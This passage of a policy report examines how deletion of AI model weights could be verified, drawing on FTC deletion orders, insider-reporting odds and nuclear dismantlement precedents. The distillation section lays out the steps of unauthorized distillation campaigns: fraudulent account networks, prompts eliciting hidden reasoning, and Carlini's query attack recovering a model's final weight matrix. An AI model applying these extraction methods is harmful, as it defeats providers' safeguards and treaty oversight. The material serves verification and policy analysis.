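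| WW and Kurbo, 2022 | Children's data collected without proper consent, and models developed with it | 90 days for the models | The same |
| Rite Aid, 2023 | Facial-recognition images and any algorithms developed with them | None in the FTC's announcement | Yearly certification by the chief executive that the company is following the order |
| Clarifai, 2026 | 3 million dating-site photos and the models trained on them | None reported | Certification to the FTC for the data, and an assurance to a congresswoman's office for the models |
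| Anthropic, 2025 | Pirated book files and all copies made from them | 30 days after final judgment | Written certification to the authors' lawyers |

The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* with Everalbum, a photo-storage company, covers any model that the company developed even partly from the users' data. Everalbum did not have to list its copies, explain how it erased them or let anyone watch. The FTC could demand records, but it could interview only staff who agreed, and they could bring a lawyer. If another law or court required Everalbum to keep any files, it had to describe them and name the legal duty, then swear to their deletion within 30 days after the duty ended.

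According to the FTC (2022), WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo marketed a weight-loss app to children as young as eight. The companies also paid a $1.5 million penalty. The order's terms for models, which the law firm Wiley quotes in *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022), match those in Everalbum's order.

The drugstore chain Rite Aid had used facial recognition to look for shoplifters. The FTC required it to instruct third parties to delete their images and algorithms as well. The instruction is not evidence that the third parties complied.

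Clarifai received its photos from the dating site OkCupid in 2014. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that the company also denied having shared the data with third parties, in effect a non-transfer claim covering about twelve years. Clarifai did not respond when asked how many models it had deleted or how long it had used them. The FTC may order fewer deletions in future. Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies* reports that, on the day the agency announced the OkCupid settlement, Commissioner Mark Meador said such orders were seen as "the more extreme measures", but did not rule them out.

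Anthropic's case concerned training files. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) lets the company keep scanned copies of the same books, and provides for a written certification without mentioning an oath. One objector wanted Anthropic's models deleted too. In the same court's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), the judge ruled that this request went beyond the settlement, and cited Anthropic's assurance that none of its commercially released language models had the pirated collections in their training data. That assurance does not cover models the company never released.

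### What an oath adds

Under US federal law, perjury can bring up to five years in prison, but only if the person did not believe the statement. A manager who overlooks a backup and signs in good faith has not committed perjury. The company may still face civil penalties for violating the deletion order, so it has a reason to search before anyone signs. Because the manager may not know about a copy that an engineer kept, a verifier would learn more from separate statements by everyone who ran the training, storage and backup systems.

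An oath gives less assurance against a holder that intends to cheat. It lowers the verifier's suspicion only to the extent that some cheats would refuse to sign. If a rival sees a 30% chance of a hidden copy, and only one cheat in ten would refuse to lie under oath, a signed statement lowers the rival's estimate to just 28%. The effect is probably even smaller between states, because a government that orders an official to lie will not prosecute the official for lying.

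### Promises of deletion that were later tested

In December 2015 *The Guardian* reported that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on Facebook users from a researcher, Aleksandr Kogan. Facebook demanded that everyone who had received the data destroy it and certify that they had. On March 16, 2018, Facebook said that Kogan, Cambridge Analytica and a former employee, Christopher Wylie, had all provided certifications, but that it had since received reports that some of the data still existed. *The New York Times* reported the next day that it had seen some of the raw data. Cambridge Analytica said it had deleted everything. Wylie told *The Observer* that Facebook had merely asked him to tick a box on a form and post it back. By the time of the FTC's deletion order in 2019, Cambridge Analytica had filed for bankruptcy.

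Criminals make similar promises when they demand money to delete stolen files. In February 2024 Britain's National Crime Agency and its foreign partners seized the systems of LockBit, a group that encrypted victims' computers and threatened to publish their data. The agency announced that some of the data it found there belonged to victims who had paid. LockBit needed future victims to believe it would keep its word, or they would not pay. But this gave it a reason to keep only the promises that victims could check, and they could not check whether it had deleted their data.

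PowerSchool, which sells software to schools, paid a ransom after hackers stole student and teacher records in December 2024. It received a video that supposedly showed the hackers deleting the data. In May 2025 the company confirmed that someone was extorting several of its customers, using samples that matched the stolen records. It said it had known the hackers might not delete the data, despite their assurances and evidence. The video had the same weakness as film of the state crushing its drives, because it showed only one copy.

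These cases do not show how often people break promises to delete data. Kept promises rarely make the news because there is nothing to discover, and a broken one stays unknown if the holder keeps the file and says nothing. The data in these cases came to light through an insider and reporters, a police seizure and a new extortion attempt. If a state kept a model in a safe, it might never be discovered in any of these ways. Ransomware groups are also a poor guide to how companies supervised by a regulator behave.

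### Why insiders are useful to a verifier

An insider can reveal a copy on a device that inspectors do not know exists. Even an approximate location helps, because inspectors can then search one building instead of a whole country. Interviews can also correct mistakes in an honest declaration. An engineer may remember a backup that the log omits, and inspectors can question several people separately and compare the storage sites they name.

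*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls whistleblower programs and interviews "likely to be effective". It gives these reasons:

- Other agreements and industries have used them before.
- They need no new technology.
- They can test many kinds of claim, including loosely worded promises that are difficult to turn into a technical check.

The report rates both as highly feasible, with less than a year needed to develop them. That rating concerns how soon countries could have such programs, not how often the programs would expose a hidden drive. MIRI's *Summary*, a shorter account from March 2026, puts less emphasis on them, presenting whistleblower programs as additional verification and mentioning interviews only in a footnote.

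Rewards could persuade more people to talk. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million, and in 2023 it awarded one person almost $279 million. The parties to a treaty could put a similar sum into a fund in advance and pay it when a tip leads inspectors to an undeclared copy. They would also have to offer relocation, because informants who stayed might be imprisoned and have little use for the money.

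### How many people have to know

Let q be the chance that a person who knows about the hidden copy reports it in a given year. If n people know for t years and decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is:

D = 1 − (1 − q)^(n × t)

The table gives this chance after ten years.

| People who know | If 1% report each year | If 0.1% report each year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18% | 2% |
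| 20 | 87% | 18% |
| 200 | Over 99.9% | 86% |

A secret training run on thousands of chips might involve hundreds of people, including those who supply the chips and electricity, while hiding a drive might involve only an official who gives the order and an engineer who spends less than half an hour making the copy. The state can choose two people it trusts completely, so they are probably less likely than average to report it. But the number of people who know about the copy grows whenever someone new takes over the drive, because those who change jobs still know about it.

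The same formula shows when the risk might deter a state. If the copy is worth V to the state, and exposure would cost it C, hiding the copy pays on average as long as:

D < V / (V + C)

If exposure would harm the state four times as much as the copy would benefit it, hiding the copy is worthwhile only while the chance of exposure is below 20%. If two people know about the copy and each has a 1% chance per year of revealing it, the risk over ten years is just under 20%. A third person raises it to 26%, and hiding the copy is no longer worthwhile.

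Insiders are therefore a bigger threat to a state that uses its hidden model than to one that only stores it. Running the model requires chips and operators, and people who receive the results may ask where they came from.

AI agents could further reduce the number of people involved, because an agent with access to the storage system could make the copy without an engineer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that countries agree to train their AI systems to refuse to help violate treaties. It estimates that developing this would take from 1 to 100 years, and warns that people can persuade current models to break such rules.

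### When a state can punish disclosure

A closed state can watch its engineers' communications, stop them from leaving and punish their families. Insiders could therefore be least likely to talk in the country where the rival most needs them to. A democracy can punish disclosure severely too. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear site, gave *The Sunday Times* photographs he had taken inside. Israeli agents abducted him in Rome, and he spent 18 years in prison.

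*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* tries to answer this objection with asylum guarantees, reporting channels that can withstand intense state surveillance, and interviews in neutral places. These would help an engineer who can travel with their family. But the host state decides who gets a passport, and it could coach the people it allows to attend interviews. The verifier could insist on choosing interviewees from the staff list, but the state might leave the engineer with the drive off that list.

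Silence from insiders is therefore much stronger evidence in some countries than in others. Suppose the rival again starts with a 30% estimate that a copy exists, and nobody reports one for ten years. If 20 people would have to know about the copy, each with a 1% chance of reporting it per year, the estimate falls to about 5%. If only two people would have to know, each with a 0.1% chance per year, it stays at almost 30%.

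A refusal to speak is also hard to interpret. In January 2003 Hans Blix, the head of the United Nations inspectors in Iraq, told the Security Council that his team had asked 11 people in Baghdad for interviews. None would speak without Iraqi officials present. American-led search teams found no stockpiles of banned weapons after the invasion that March, so the people who refused, who had seemed to be hiding something, may simply have been afraid.

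Some witnesses also lie. An Iraqi defector code-named Curveball told German intelligence about mobile biological weapons laboratories, and the United States used his account to argue for invading Iraq in 2003. He admitted in 2011 that he had invented it. Large rewards would attract more false stories, so the verifier should treat a tip as a reason to search and pay only for what the search finds.

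A witness who can still reach the hidden copy could offer better proof. Before deletion, the two sides could divide the weights file into small pieces and record a hash of each. Years later, the verifier could ask the witness for several randomly chosen pieces and compare their hashes with the record. Matching hashes would show that the weights still exist, without requiring the witness to smuggle out the whole model. They would not show who had kept the weights, since the witness could have stolen a copy before the state deleted its own.

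## Passing on a model's abilities without its weights

The state with the trillion-weight model could keep every copy at home and still help an ally build a model almost as good. It could use the model to answer the ally's questions, and the ally could train its own model on the answers. No insider could report a hidden copy, because none would exist.

### How ability differs from the file

Transferring the file gives another party the original weights, or data from which it can restore them, while transferring the model's abilities gives it different weights that can do much the same work. The new model may have a different architecture and size, so comparing the two files number by number would not show a connection.

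Researchers call the original model the teacher and the one that learns from it the student. One way to measure how much ability has passed between them is:

share of the gap closed = (S − S₀) / (T − S₀)

T is the teacher's score on a test, S is the student's score after learning from the teacher, and S₀ is what the student could score without the teacher. If S₀ is 40%, S is 70% and T is 80%, the student has closed three-quarters of the gap between S₀ and T.

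A pledge not to transfer the weights does not restrict any of this. The state could let its ally ask the model unlimited questions and see its complete reasoning and the probability of every possible next token, all without breaking the pledge.

### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes it as a widely used and legitimate method, which AI companies apply to their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A competitor that does it without permission would typically go through these steps:

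1. It chooses an ability, such as data analysis, and writes thousands of prompts that exercise it.
2. It sends them through many accounts, often using resellers. Anthropic found one network that managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.
3. It collects the answers, with the reasoning if it can get it. Anthropic reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out.
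4. It throws away bad answers, for example by running code on tests or comparing mathematical results with known solutions.
5. It trains the student to predict the remaining text, one token at a time.

The training uses the same kind of loss as any other language model. The student usually sees only the token that the teacher picked, not the probabilities behind the choice, but over many answers this is enough. If the teacher gives token *y* the probability p(y) and the student gives it q(y), the student's average loss is:

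average loss = −Σ p(y) · log q(y)

The average loss is lowest when q equals p. Suppose the teacher continues some text with "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20% of the time. A student that gives each word a 50% probability has an average loss of 0.69, while one that has learned the 80–20 split has an average loss of 0.50. The student matches the teacher only on text resembling what the competitor collected, so the choice of prompts matters a lot.

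The teacher model can also grade the student model's attempts. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude score answers against a rubric, and such scores serve as the reward in trial-and-error training.

All of this goes through the service's ordinary answers to users. A verifier that reran the teacher's answers would find them genuine, and an egress limit would have to be extremely low to matter. A thousand answers of 5,000 tokens each take up about 20 megabytes, a fifth of the 100 megabytes a day allowed in the earlier example. Individual prompts don't look suspicious either. Anthropic's example is an instruction to act as an expert data analyst, which becomes suspicious only when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

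### Queries that recover actual weights

Queries can also reveal some of the weights themselves. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini and colleagues (2024) recovered the final weight matrix of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20.

The attack relies on the model's final step, which multiplies a list of *d* internal numbers, x, by a table W with one row for each token in the vocabulary:

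scores = W · x

With 50,000 tokens, each answer comes with 50,000 scores, but only *d* numbers determine them. If *d* were 2, any third list of scores would be a combination of two others. An attacker who collects enough lists can count how many are independent, which gives *d*, and then work out W except for an unknown mixing of its columns. Carlini and colleagues also found *d* for the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its whole table would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google changed their services in response.

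For a trillion-weight model with a vocabulary of 160,000 and 7,000 internal numbers, that table would hold 1.1 billion weights, about 0.1% of the total. Cryptographers have also extracted complete but much smaller networks. In 2020 Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov recovered one with 100,000 weights using about three million queries. Their method needed very precise outputs and a network with a simple structure. Distillation avoids the difficulty of extracting weights because the student model doesn't need the teacher's weights.

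### How much a student gains

The most useful comparison is in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), for which DeepSeek trained two copies of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba. The Qwen model has 32 billion weights, about a twentieth as many as DeepSeek's own reasoning model, R1. DeepSeek trained one copy on about 800,000 examples prepared mostly with R1, and the other through a long run of trial and error without R1's answers.

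| Test | Student without R1's answers | Student with R1's answers | R1 | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 47.0% | 72.6% | 79.8% | 78% |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 40.2% | 57.2% | 65.9% | 66% |
| MATH-500, mathematics | 91.6% | 94.3% | 97.3% | 47% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 55.0% | 62.1% | 71.5% | 43% |

DeepSeek had full access to its teacher's reasoning, so an outsider would probably gain less from the same number of answers. The tests also measure the skills the examples were meant to teach.

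Passing on a narrow ability can take very little data. In *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) trained another 32-billion-weight Qwen model on 1,000 questions with reasoning from a Google model. Training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the Qwen model went from 8 correct answers to 15, and the Google model got 18. But Alibaba had already trained the Qwen model on trillions of tokens, and the 1,000 examples seem mainly to have taught it to use what it knew.

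Judging a student model by how it sounds can overstate what it has learned. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) trained weaker models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters considered about 70% of the students' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. But the students had mostly copied ChatGPT's style, and they hardly improved on tests of knowledge and skills that the training examples did not cover.

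### The campaigns that US agencies and companies describe

On September 8, 2026, the NSA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They describe distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement".

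Anthropic has published the most detailed counts, beginning in February 2026. AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes a letter the company sent to two senators in June. Three more figures come from reports on its September threat study. The radio station WDEZ gives the figure for Alibaba, The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* gives Moonshot's, and 金融界's *偷把用户请求转接Claude？* (2026) gives DeepSeek's.

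| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Up to February 2026 | Over 150,000 | About 24,000 for DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together |
| Moonshot | Up to February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | |
| MiniMax | Up to February 2026 | Over 13 million | |
| Alibaba | April 22 to June 5, 2026 | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 |
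| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million | 5,380 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million | Not reported |

The two periods for Alibaba overlap, so their counts can't be added. At the peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, 3,500 accounts would each have averaged about one exchange every 100 seconds around the clock. The agencies recommend looking for this kind of usage and suggest subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive. They add that the Chinese companies already test the quality of answers to detect such measures.

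Anthropic accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of using a method that is harder to detect. It says they forwarded their own customers' questions to Claude, presented Claude's answers as their own models' work, and kept those answers as training data. Such prompts come from real people with varied needs, so they lack the repetition that exposes prompts written for distillation.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation, first seen in early July 2026, that manipulated its models into reproducing reasoning the company withholds from users. The operators did not break its encryption. *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* (Downing, 2026) reports 16,000 extraction requests from 4,000 accounts. This is far fewer than Anthropic reported, but sixteen times the number of examples used in *s1*.

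China rejects the accusations. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) quotes China's foreign ministry calling on the United States to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears", and reports that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately comment. The commerce ministry replied, in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), that distillation is a neutral and commonly used technique, and that some American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models.

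### Weak points in the evidence

Anthropic says it traced the February campaigns through internet addresses, payment methods and request data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders can't check most of this evidence. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence linking its case to people associated with Moonshot.

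The advisory's dates are also inconsistent. It lists twelve American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and at least eight of the twelve came out after that. Later updates to V3 and R1 could account for some of them. But GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in August and September 2025, after the stated period.

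Dates also matter in the dispute over Moonshot's Kimi K3. In July 2026 the White House technology official Michael Kratsios accused the company of distilling Claude Fable 5, as Chow (2026) reports in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*. 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* quotes a Moonshot employee, Randy Xia, who joked that the company must have set a world record, since Fable came out on July 1 and K3 on July 15. But AsiaOne's story shows that Anthropic had to disable access to Fable after US restrictions on June 12, so some customers were using it at least a month before K3 came out. Two weeks would also be enough for a last round of training on collected answers, though not for training K3 from scratch. None of this establishes that Moonshot distilled Fable. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*,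 cites researchers who see no proof and point to K3's own technical innovations.

Counting tokens does not show how much distillation contributed. Ten billion tokens would be less than 0.1% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek first trained V3, yet in *s1* a few million well-chosen tokens nearly doubled a model's score. Only the accused companies could measure the contribution, by training the same model again without the distilled data and comparing the two.

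### Retraining after deletion

A holder that deletes its weights but keeps the data, code and chips can train the model again. A pledge that identifies the model by its hash or its descent would not cover the new weights.

What deletion costs such a holder is mostly time. Suppose the original training took 90 days and the holder keeps the same chips. If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, as in the estimate MIRI cites, then:

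days to retrain after *t* years = 90 / 3^t

Retraining would take 30 days after one year and 10 days after two. It might take less if the holder had saved many of the model's answers before deleting the model. At 5,000 tokens per answer, 800,000 answers would take up about 16 GB, which fits easily on a memory card that inspectors would struggle to find.

Costs have fallen at a similar rate in practice. In January 2026 Andrej Karpathy, who wrote the short Llama program mentioned earlier, reported training a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-2 for about $73, in three hours on eight H100 chips. He estimated that training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, which implies a 590-fold drop in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. GPT-2 had only 1.5 billion weights, and the cost of matching its successors may not fall at the same rate.

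The price of a single training run can also understate what it costs to reproduce a model. DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for V3 excludes its earlier research and failed experiments, as the company acknowledged at the time. The US agencies call the figure misleading because it leaves out the true cost of distilled data. A holder that retrains its own deleted model has already paid for the research and the data.

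Another country would need the know-how as well as the chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways to steal this know-how and conclude that protecting it from the most capable states could mean restricting where researchers travel and whom they talk to.

### What guarding the weights still protects

Custody of a model's weights may still matter even if rivals can distill the model and its owner can retrain it. The usual argument is that distilled models lag behind the original, cost money to make and depend on continued access to it.

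How many months a student model lags behind its teacher is uncertain. According to the US agencies, companies that distill on an industrial scale develop their models much faster, and Anthropic writes that a competitor can acquire abilities in a fraction of the time it would need to develop them alone. Both comparisons are with independent development, so they don't measure the lag.

A student doesn't have to stay behind its teacher, either. ABC News quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, claiming that because the Chinese distill American models, "they can never get ahead of us". This would be true of a student that only imitated its teacher's average answer, but developers can choose to keep only the correct answers. If the teacher solves a hard problem 40% of the time and they ask it eight times, the chance of getting at least one correct solution is 1 − 0.6^8, or about 98%. A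 student trained on those solutions may solve such problems more often than its teacher, and its developers can then add trial-and-error training of their own.

The price of the answers is a weak obstacle to distillation. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens each, they would have cost about $1.5 million at an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens. Building a capable student and training it on that much text costs far more. Anthropic argues that distilling at scale therefore requires advanced chips, and that export controls on chips limit it. The company has long supported those controls. However, *s1* shows that someone who starts from a good open model needs few chips to add a narrow skill.

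Access is the most important difference between distilling a model and stealing its weights. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A distiller can't do that with an unreleased model, and The Next Web reports that all the campaigns in Anthropic's September study targeted generally available models, not the more restricted Mythos. If a company uses a model internally for three months before selling access to it, and a distiller then needs three months to catch up, the distiller is six months behind. A thief who takes the weights on the first day isn't behind, and can keep using them after the company closes every suspicious account.

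Custody of the trillion-weight model therefore matters most while the state keeps the model to itself. If the state sells access, guarding the weights may preserve only a temporary lead in the skills that customers can test. If the state later deletes the weights, any student models already trained on the model's answers will still work, and the state cannot delete them.

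## Nuclear warhead dismantlement as a precedent

Nuclear powers have worked on a similar problem since the 1960s. A state that promises to dismantle a warhead has to convince a rival that it took apart a real weapon, without letting the rival's inspectors learn how the weapon works. Inspectors from countries without nuclear weapons face a further limit, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) forbids nuclear powers to help such countries make a bomb. *Verification of Nuclear Weapon Dismantlement* (Anderson, Beach and colleagues, 2012) reports that Britain takes this to mean that an inspection must not reveal any design information.

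Almost everything known about verifying warhead dismantlement comes from exercises and laboratory tests. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) write in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* that no state has yet tried to verify the dismantlement of warheads under an agreement with another party. Treaties between Washington and Moscow mainly limited missiles, bombers and launchers, which are easier to observe than warheads. The last of those treaties, New START, expired in February 2026.

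### Telling real weapons from fakes

In 1967 the US government ran an exercise called Field Test 34 to test whether inspectors could recognize a real weapon (Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*). Over four months, 26 inspectors at four nuclear plants followed the destruction of 72 objects, of which 40 were real weapons due for retirement and 32 were fakes. The inspectors worked in small teams with different levels of access.

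| What a team could do with each object | Correct calls, real or fake | Classified details exposed during the whole exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Examine, measure and weigh the outside | 48% | 34 |
| Also look through open panels and use Geiger counters | 68% | 41 |
| Also take photographs and identify radioactive materials | 75% | 60 |
| Also study X-ray images | 80% | 112 |

An inspector who called every object real would have been right 56% of the time, more often than the teams with the least access. Teams with more access did better, but they were still wrong about one object in five, and the added access exposed more secrets. These results may be somewhat worse than those of a real inspection, because the organizers made no attempt to hide classified details and designed one type of fake to fool even the best-equipped teams.

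The inspectors did much worse when they checked the recovered uranium and plutonium in the host's laboratories. The organizers falsified 187 analyses, for example by remotely adjusting an instrument so that it overstated the share of uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs. The inspectors caught seven, mostly because equipment malfunctioned or laboratory staff made mistakes. Cliff and colleagues point out that a state that falsified 20 analyses, each with a 4% risk of detection, would have a 56% chance of being caught. But the exercise showed that inspectors need control of the measuring equipment. A rival that checked a model on the holder's own computers would be vulnerable in the same way.

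In July 1989, Soviet scientists allowed unusually open measurements of a warhead aboard the cruiser *Slava* in the Black Sea. American scientists working with the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private organization, placed a detector about 70 cm from the warhead's center and recorded its gamma rays for 20 minutes. Each radioactive isotope gives off gamma rays with characteristic energies, so the recording showed that the warhead contained uranium-235 and plutonium-239. It also indicated that the uranium had once been reactor fuel.

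Most analysts believe this single reading revealed no sensitive design information, although readings from several distances might have shown how the parts were arranged. A Soviet helicopter also detected neutrons from the ship while flying past at 30 and 80 meters, but its equipment could not identify the type of warhead. Anderson and colleagues mention suggestions that the object was not a warhead. The gamma rays could show which materials were present, but not that they formed a working weapon.

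### Information barriers and custody

An information barrier is equipment that measures a secret object and reveals only an agreed yes or no. The United States, Russia and the IAEA developed a prototype during the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002. It checked that a closed container met three conditions:

- It contained plutonium.
- The plutonium had no more than one atom of plutonium-240 for every ten of plutonium-239, as weapons-grade material does.
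- The mass of plutonium was above an agreed minimum.

If the minimum were 2 kg, an inspector would see the same green light for 2.1 kg as for 6 kg. The light would also turn green for a lump of suitable plutonium that had never been in a warhead. The three parties accepted this because they aimed to keep surplus material from returning to weapons. They had considered checking whether the items came from warheads, but judged the security risks too high.

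They did not settle how inspectors could know that the barrier worked as claimed. The most workable idea was for the host to build many copies of it, let the inspectors take one away to examine, and keep the others under seal. The project ended without an agreement after new governments in both countries lost interest.

Britain and Norway combined an information barrier with custody procedures in a joint project that began in 2007. They swapped roles to protect British secrets. Norwegians played the nuclear state, "Torland", and British staff played inspectors from "Luvania". The weapon was a mock bomb called Odin, with radioactive cobalt-60 in place of plutonium. The inspectors negotiated their access during a visit in December 2008 and returned in June 2009 to follow the bomb through dismantlement:

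1. They measured the closed container with the information barrier, which confirmed that the expected radioactive material was inside.
2. They put seals on containers and photographed them. Each seal had a random pattern of particles, so software could compare photographs to see whether anyone had replaced it.
3. They searched the disassembly room with radiation detectors, then waited outside while the hosts took the bomb apart.
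4. They checked everyone and everything that left the room. They used the barrier again on the container declared to hold the bomb's core, and ordinary detectors on the rest.
5. They searched the room once more and followed the core into monitored storage.

The inspectors reported high confidence that the declared object had gone through the whole process, but they had weaker evidence that it had started as an Odin bomb. Their barrier could detect only the presence of the material, and custody began when the container entered the dismantlement site, too late to establish where the object had come from. A US Department of Energy study had reached a similar conclusion in 1997, suggesting that custody might have to begin where the weapons were deployed. The same problem arises with model weights when record-keeping starts after training.

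Nobody in the British-Norwegian exercise played the role of a cheater, so it could not measure how often these procedures would catch one. The hosts also struggled to protect themselves because they had too few escorts, and the inspectors were sometimes alone with the containers.

### Why templates need a genuine warhead

Inspectors can compare each warhead with a reference measurement, called a template, instead of checking a few agreed properties. This can expose a lump of plutonium presented as a warhead, but someone must first find a real warhead to measure for the template.

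According to Anderson and colleagues, the 1997 study suggested collecting several objects that the host declared to be of one type. Inspectors would pick a few, and a computer would check that their radiation matched and store the average under two locks, one for each side. However, if the objects were identical fakes, they would also match, and every later fake of the same kind would pass while real warheads would fail.

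The usual remedy is to take the reference warhead from a deployed missile that the inspectors choose at random. A state that put fake warheads on its missiles in case inspectors came would weaken its own forces. Inspectors therefore trust the reference because of where they found it, and use the measurement only to extend that trust to other objects.

A physical zero-knowledge comparison lets inspectors check an object against the reference without recording the secret measurement. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) demonstrated one with tubes of gel containing tiny droplets. A fast neutron can turn a droplet into a visible bubble, so the number of bubbles shows how many neutrons passed through an object placed in front of the tube.

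Before the inspection, the host secretly exposes each tube to enough neutrons to create the complement of the reference warhead's image. The inspectors then place the tubes behind the object and switch on the neutron beam. At each position, the total number of bubbles is:

total = (N_max − N_ref) + N_item

N_max is the number of bubbles the beam would produce with nothing in the way, N_ref is the number it produces behind the reference, and N_item is the number behind the inspected object. Suppose N_max is 1,200 and N_ref is 500. The host prepares the tube with 700 bubbles, and a genuine warhead adds about 500, for a total of about 1,200. The total is the same at every position, so the inspectors see a flat result that they could have predicted without the warhead. A fake that adds only 400 bubbles gives a total of 1,100.

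A dishonest host might prepare tubes to match its fakes. To prevent this, the inspectors randomly decide which set of tubes goes with the reference and which sets go with the other objects. Suppose there are *n* objects, including one genuine reference, and β is the chance that a mismatch passes unnoticed. A cheating host escapes detection with a probability of at most:

1/n + β(1 − 1/n)

With ten objects and a β of 10%, this is 19%. The inspectors can lower it by repeating the test from other angles or with other neutron energies.

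Philippe and colleagues tested the method on arrangements of aluminum and steel cubes rather than nuclear material, using seven tubes, one angle and one neutron energy. The arrangement identical to the reference gave a flat result within normal random variation. Three altered arrangements differed from the reference so much that chance would produce such a result less than once in a million billion trials. Replacing one steel cube with aluminum was harder to detect, as chance alone would produce such a difference 1.3% of the time.

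Kowitt and colleagues tested a different method on real uranium in 2026. They sent pulses of neutrons through a sample to a detector two meters away. A neutron's arrival time depends on its energy, and uranium-235 absorbs especially strongly at the energy of neutrons that arrive after about 56 microseconds. The device counts neutrons only in a short period around that time and in a later period when uranium absorbs few of them. Inspectors see the two counts and divide one by the other. A uranium foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam keeps them from calculating how much uranium-235 the sample contains.

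Highly enriched uranium gave a ratio of 0.372 and depleted uranium, standing in for a fake, gave 0.482, a difference of six times the statistical uncertainty. The device contains about 500 ordinary electronic parts and no digital chips, so both sides can X-ray the parts or take them apart. Only 15 of the parts carry the raw signal. Kowitt and colleagues have not yet tested the device on plutonium or on fakes with the right material in the wrong shape, and inspectors would still need a genuine warhead for comparison.

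### South Africa and Iraq

All these methods check objects that a state has chosen to present. To judge whether it presented everything, inspectors have to reconstruct how much it made. South Africa and Iraq both destroyed weapons before inspectors could watch, but South Africa accounted for its program much more convincingly.

South Africa had built six nuclear bombs and was working on a seventh when its government ended the program. Its engineers had taken the bombs apart by September 1991, shortly after the country joined the NPT, but President F. W. de Klerk did not disclose the program until March 1993. The government had destroyed the weapon designs, but it gave the IAEA the operating records of the plant that had enriched the uranium, let inspectors interview former staff, and allowed broad access to sites.

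Inspectors could check whether these records were physically consistent, because enrichment concentrates uranium-235 without creating any. One hundred tonnes of natural uranium contains about 711 kg of uranium-235. If the plant's waste still held 500 kg, no more than 211 kg could have gone into bombs or fuel. A plant that had made more would have needed more raw uranium or left less uranium-235 in its waste.

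The IAEA's calculation for South Africa at first showed an apparent discrepancy. After further work on the records and the waste, the agency concluded that the amounts were consistent, given the normal uncertainty in such data. It reported no indication that the declaration was incomplete, but did not claim to have accounted for every kilogram.

Iraq had to hand over its missiles and its chemical and biological weapons to United Nations inspectors after the 1991 Gulf War. Instead, it secretly destroyed many of them that summer and kept few usable records. In his January 2003 report to the Security Council, Hans Blix said that Iraq claimed to have produced about 8,500 liters of anthrax and destroyed it in 1991, but had given no convincing evidence of the destruction. An Iraqi air force document also suggested that Iraq had used 6,500 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it had declared.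 The missing bombs would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent.

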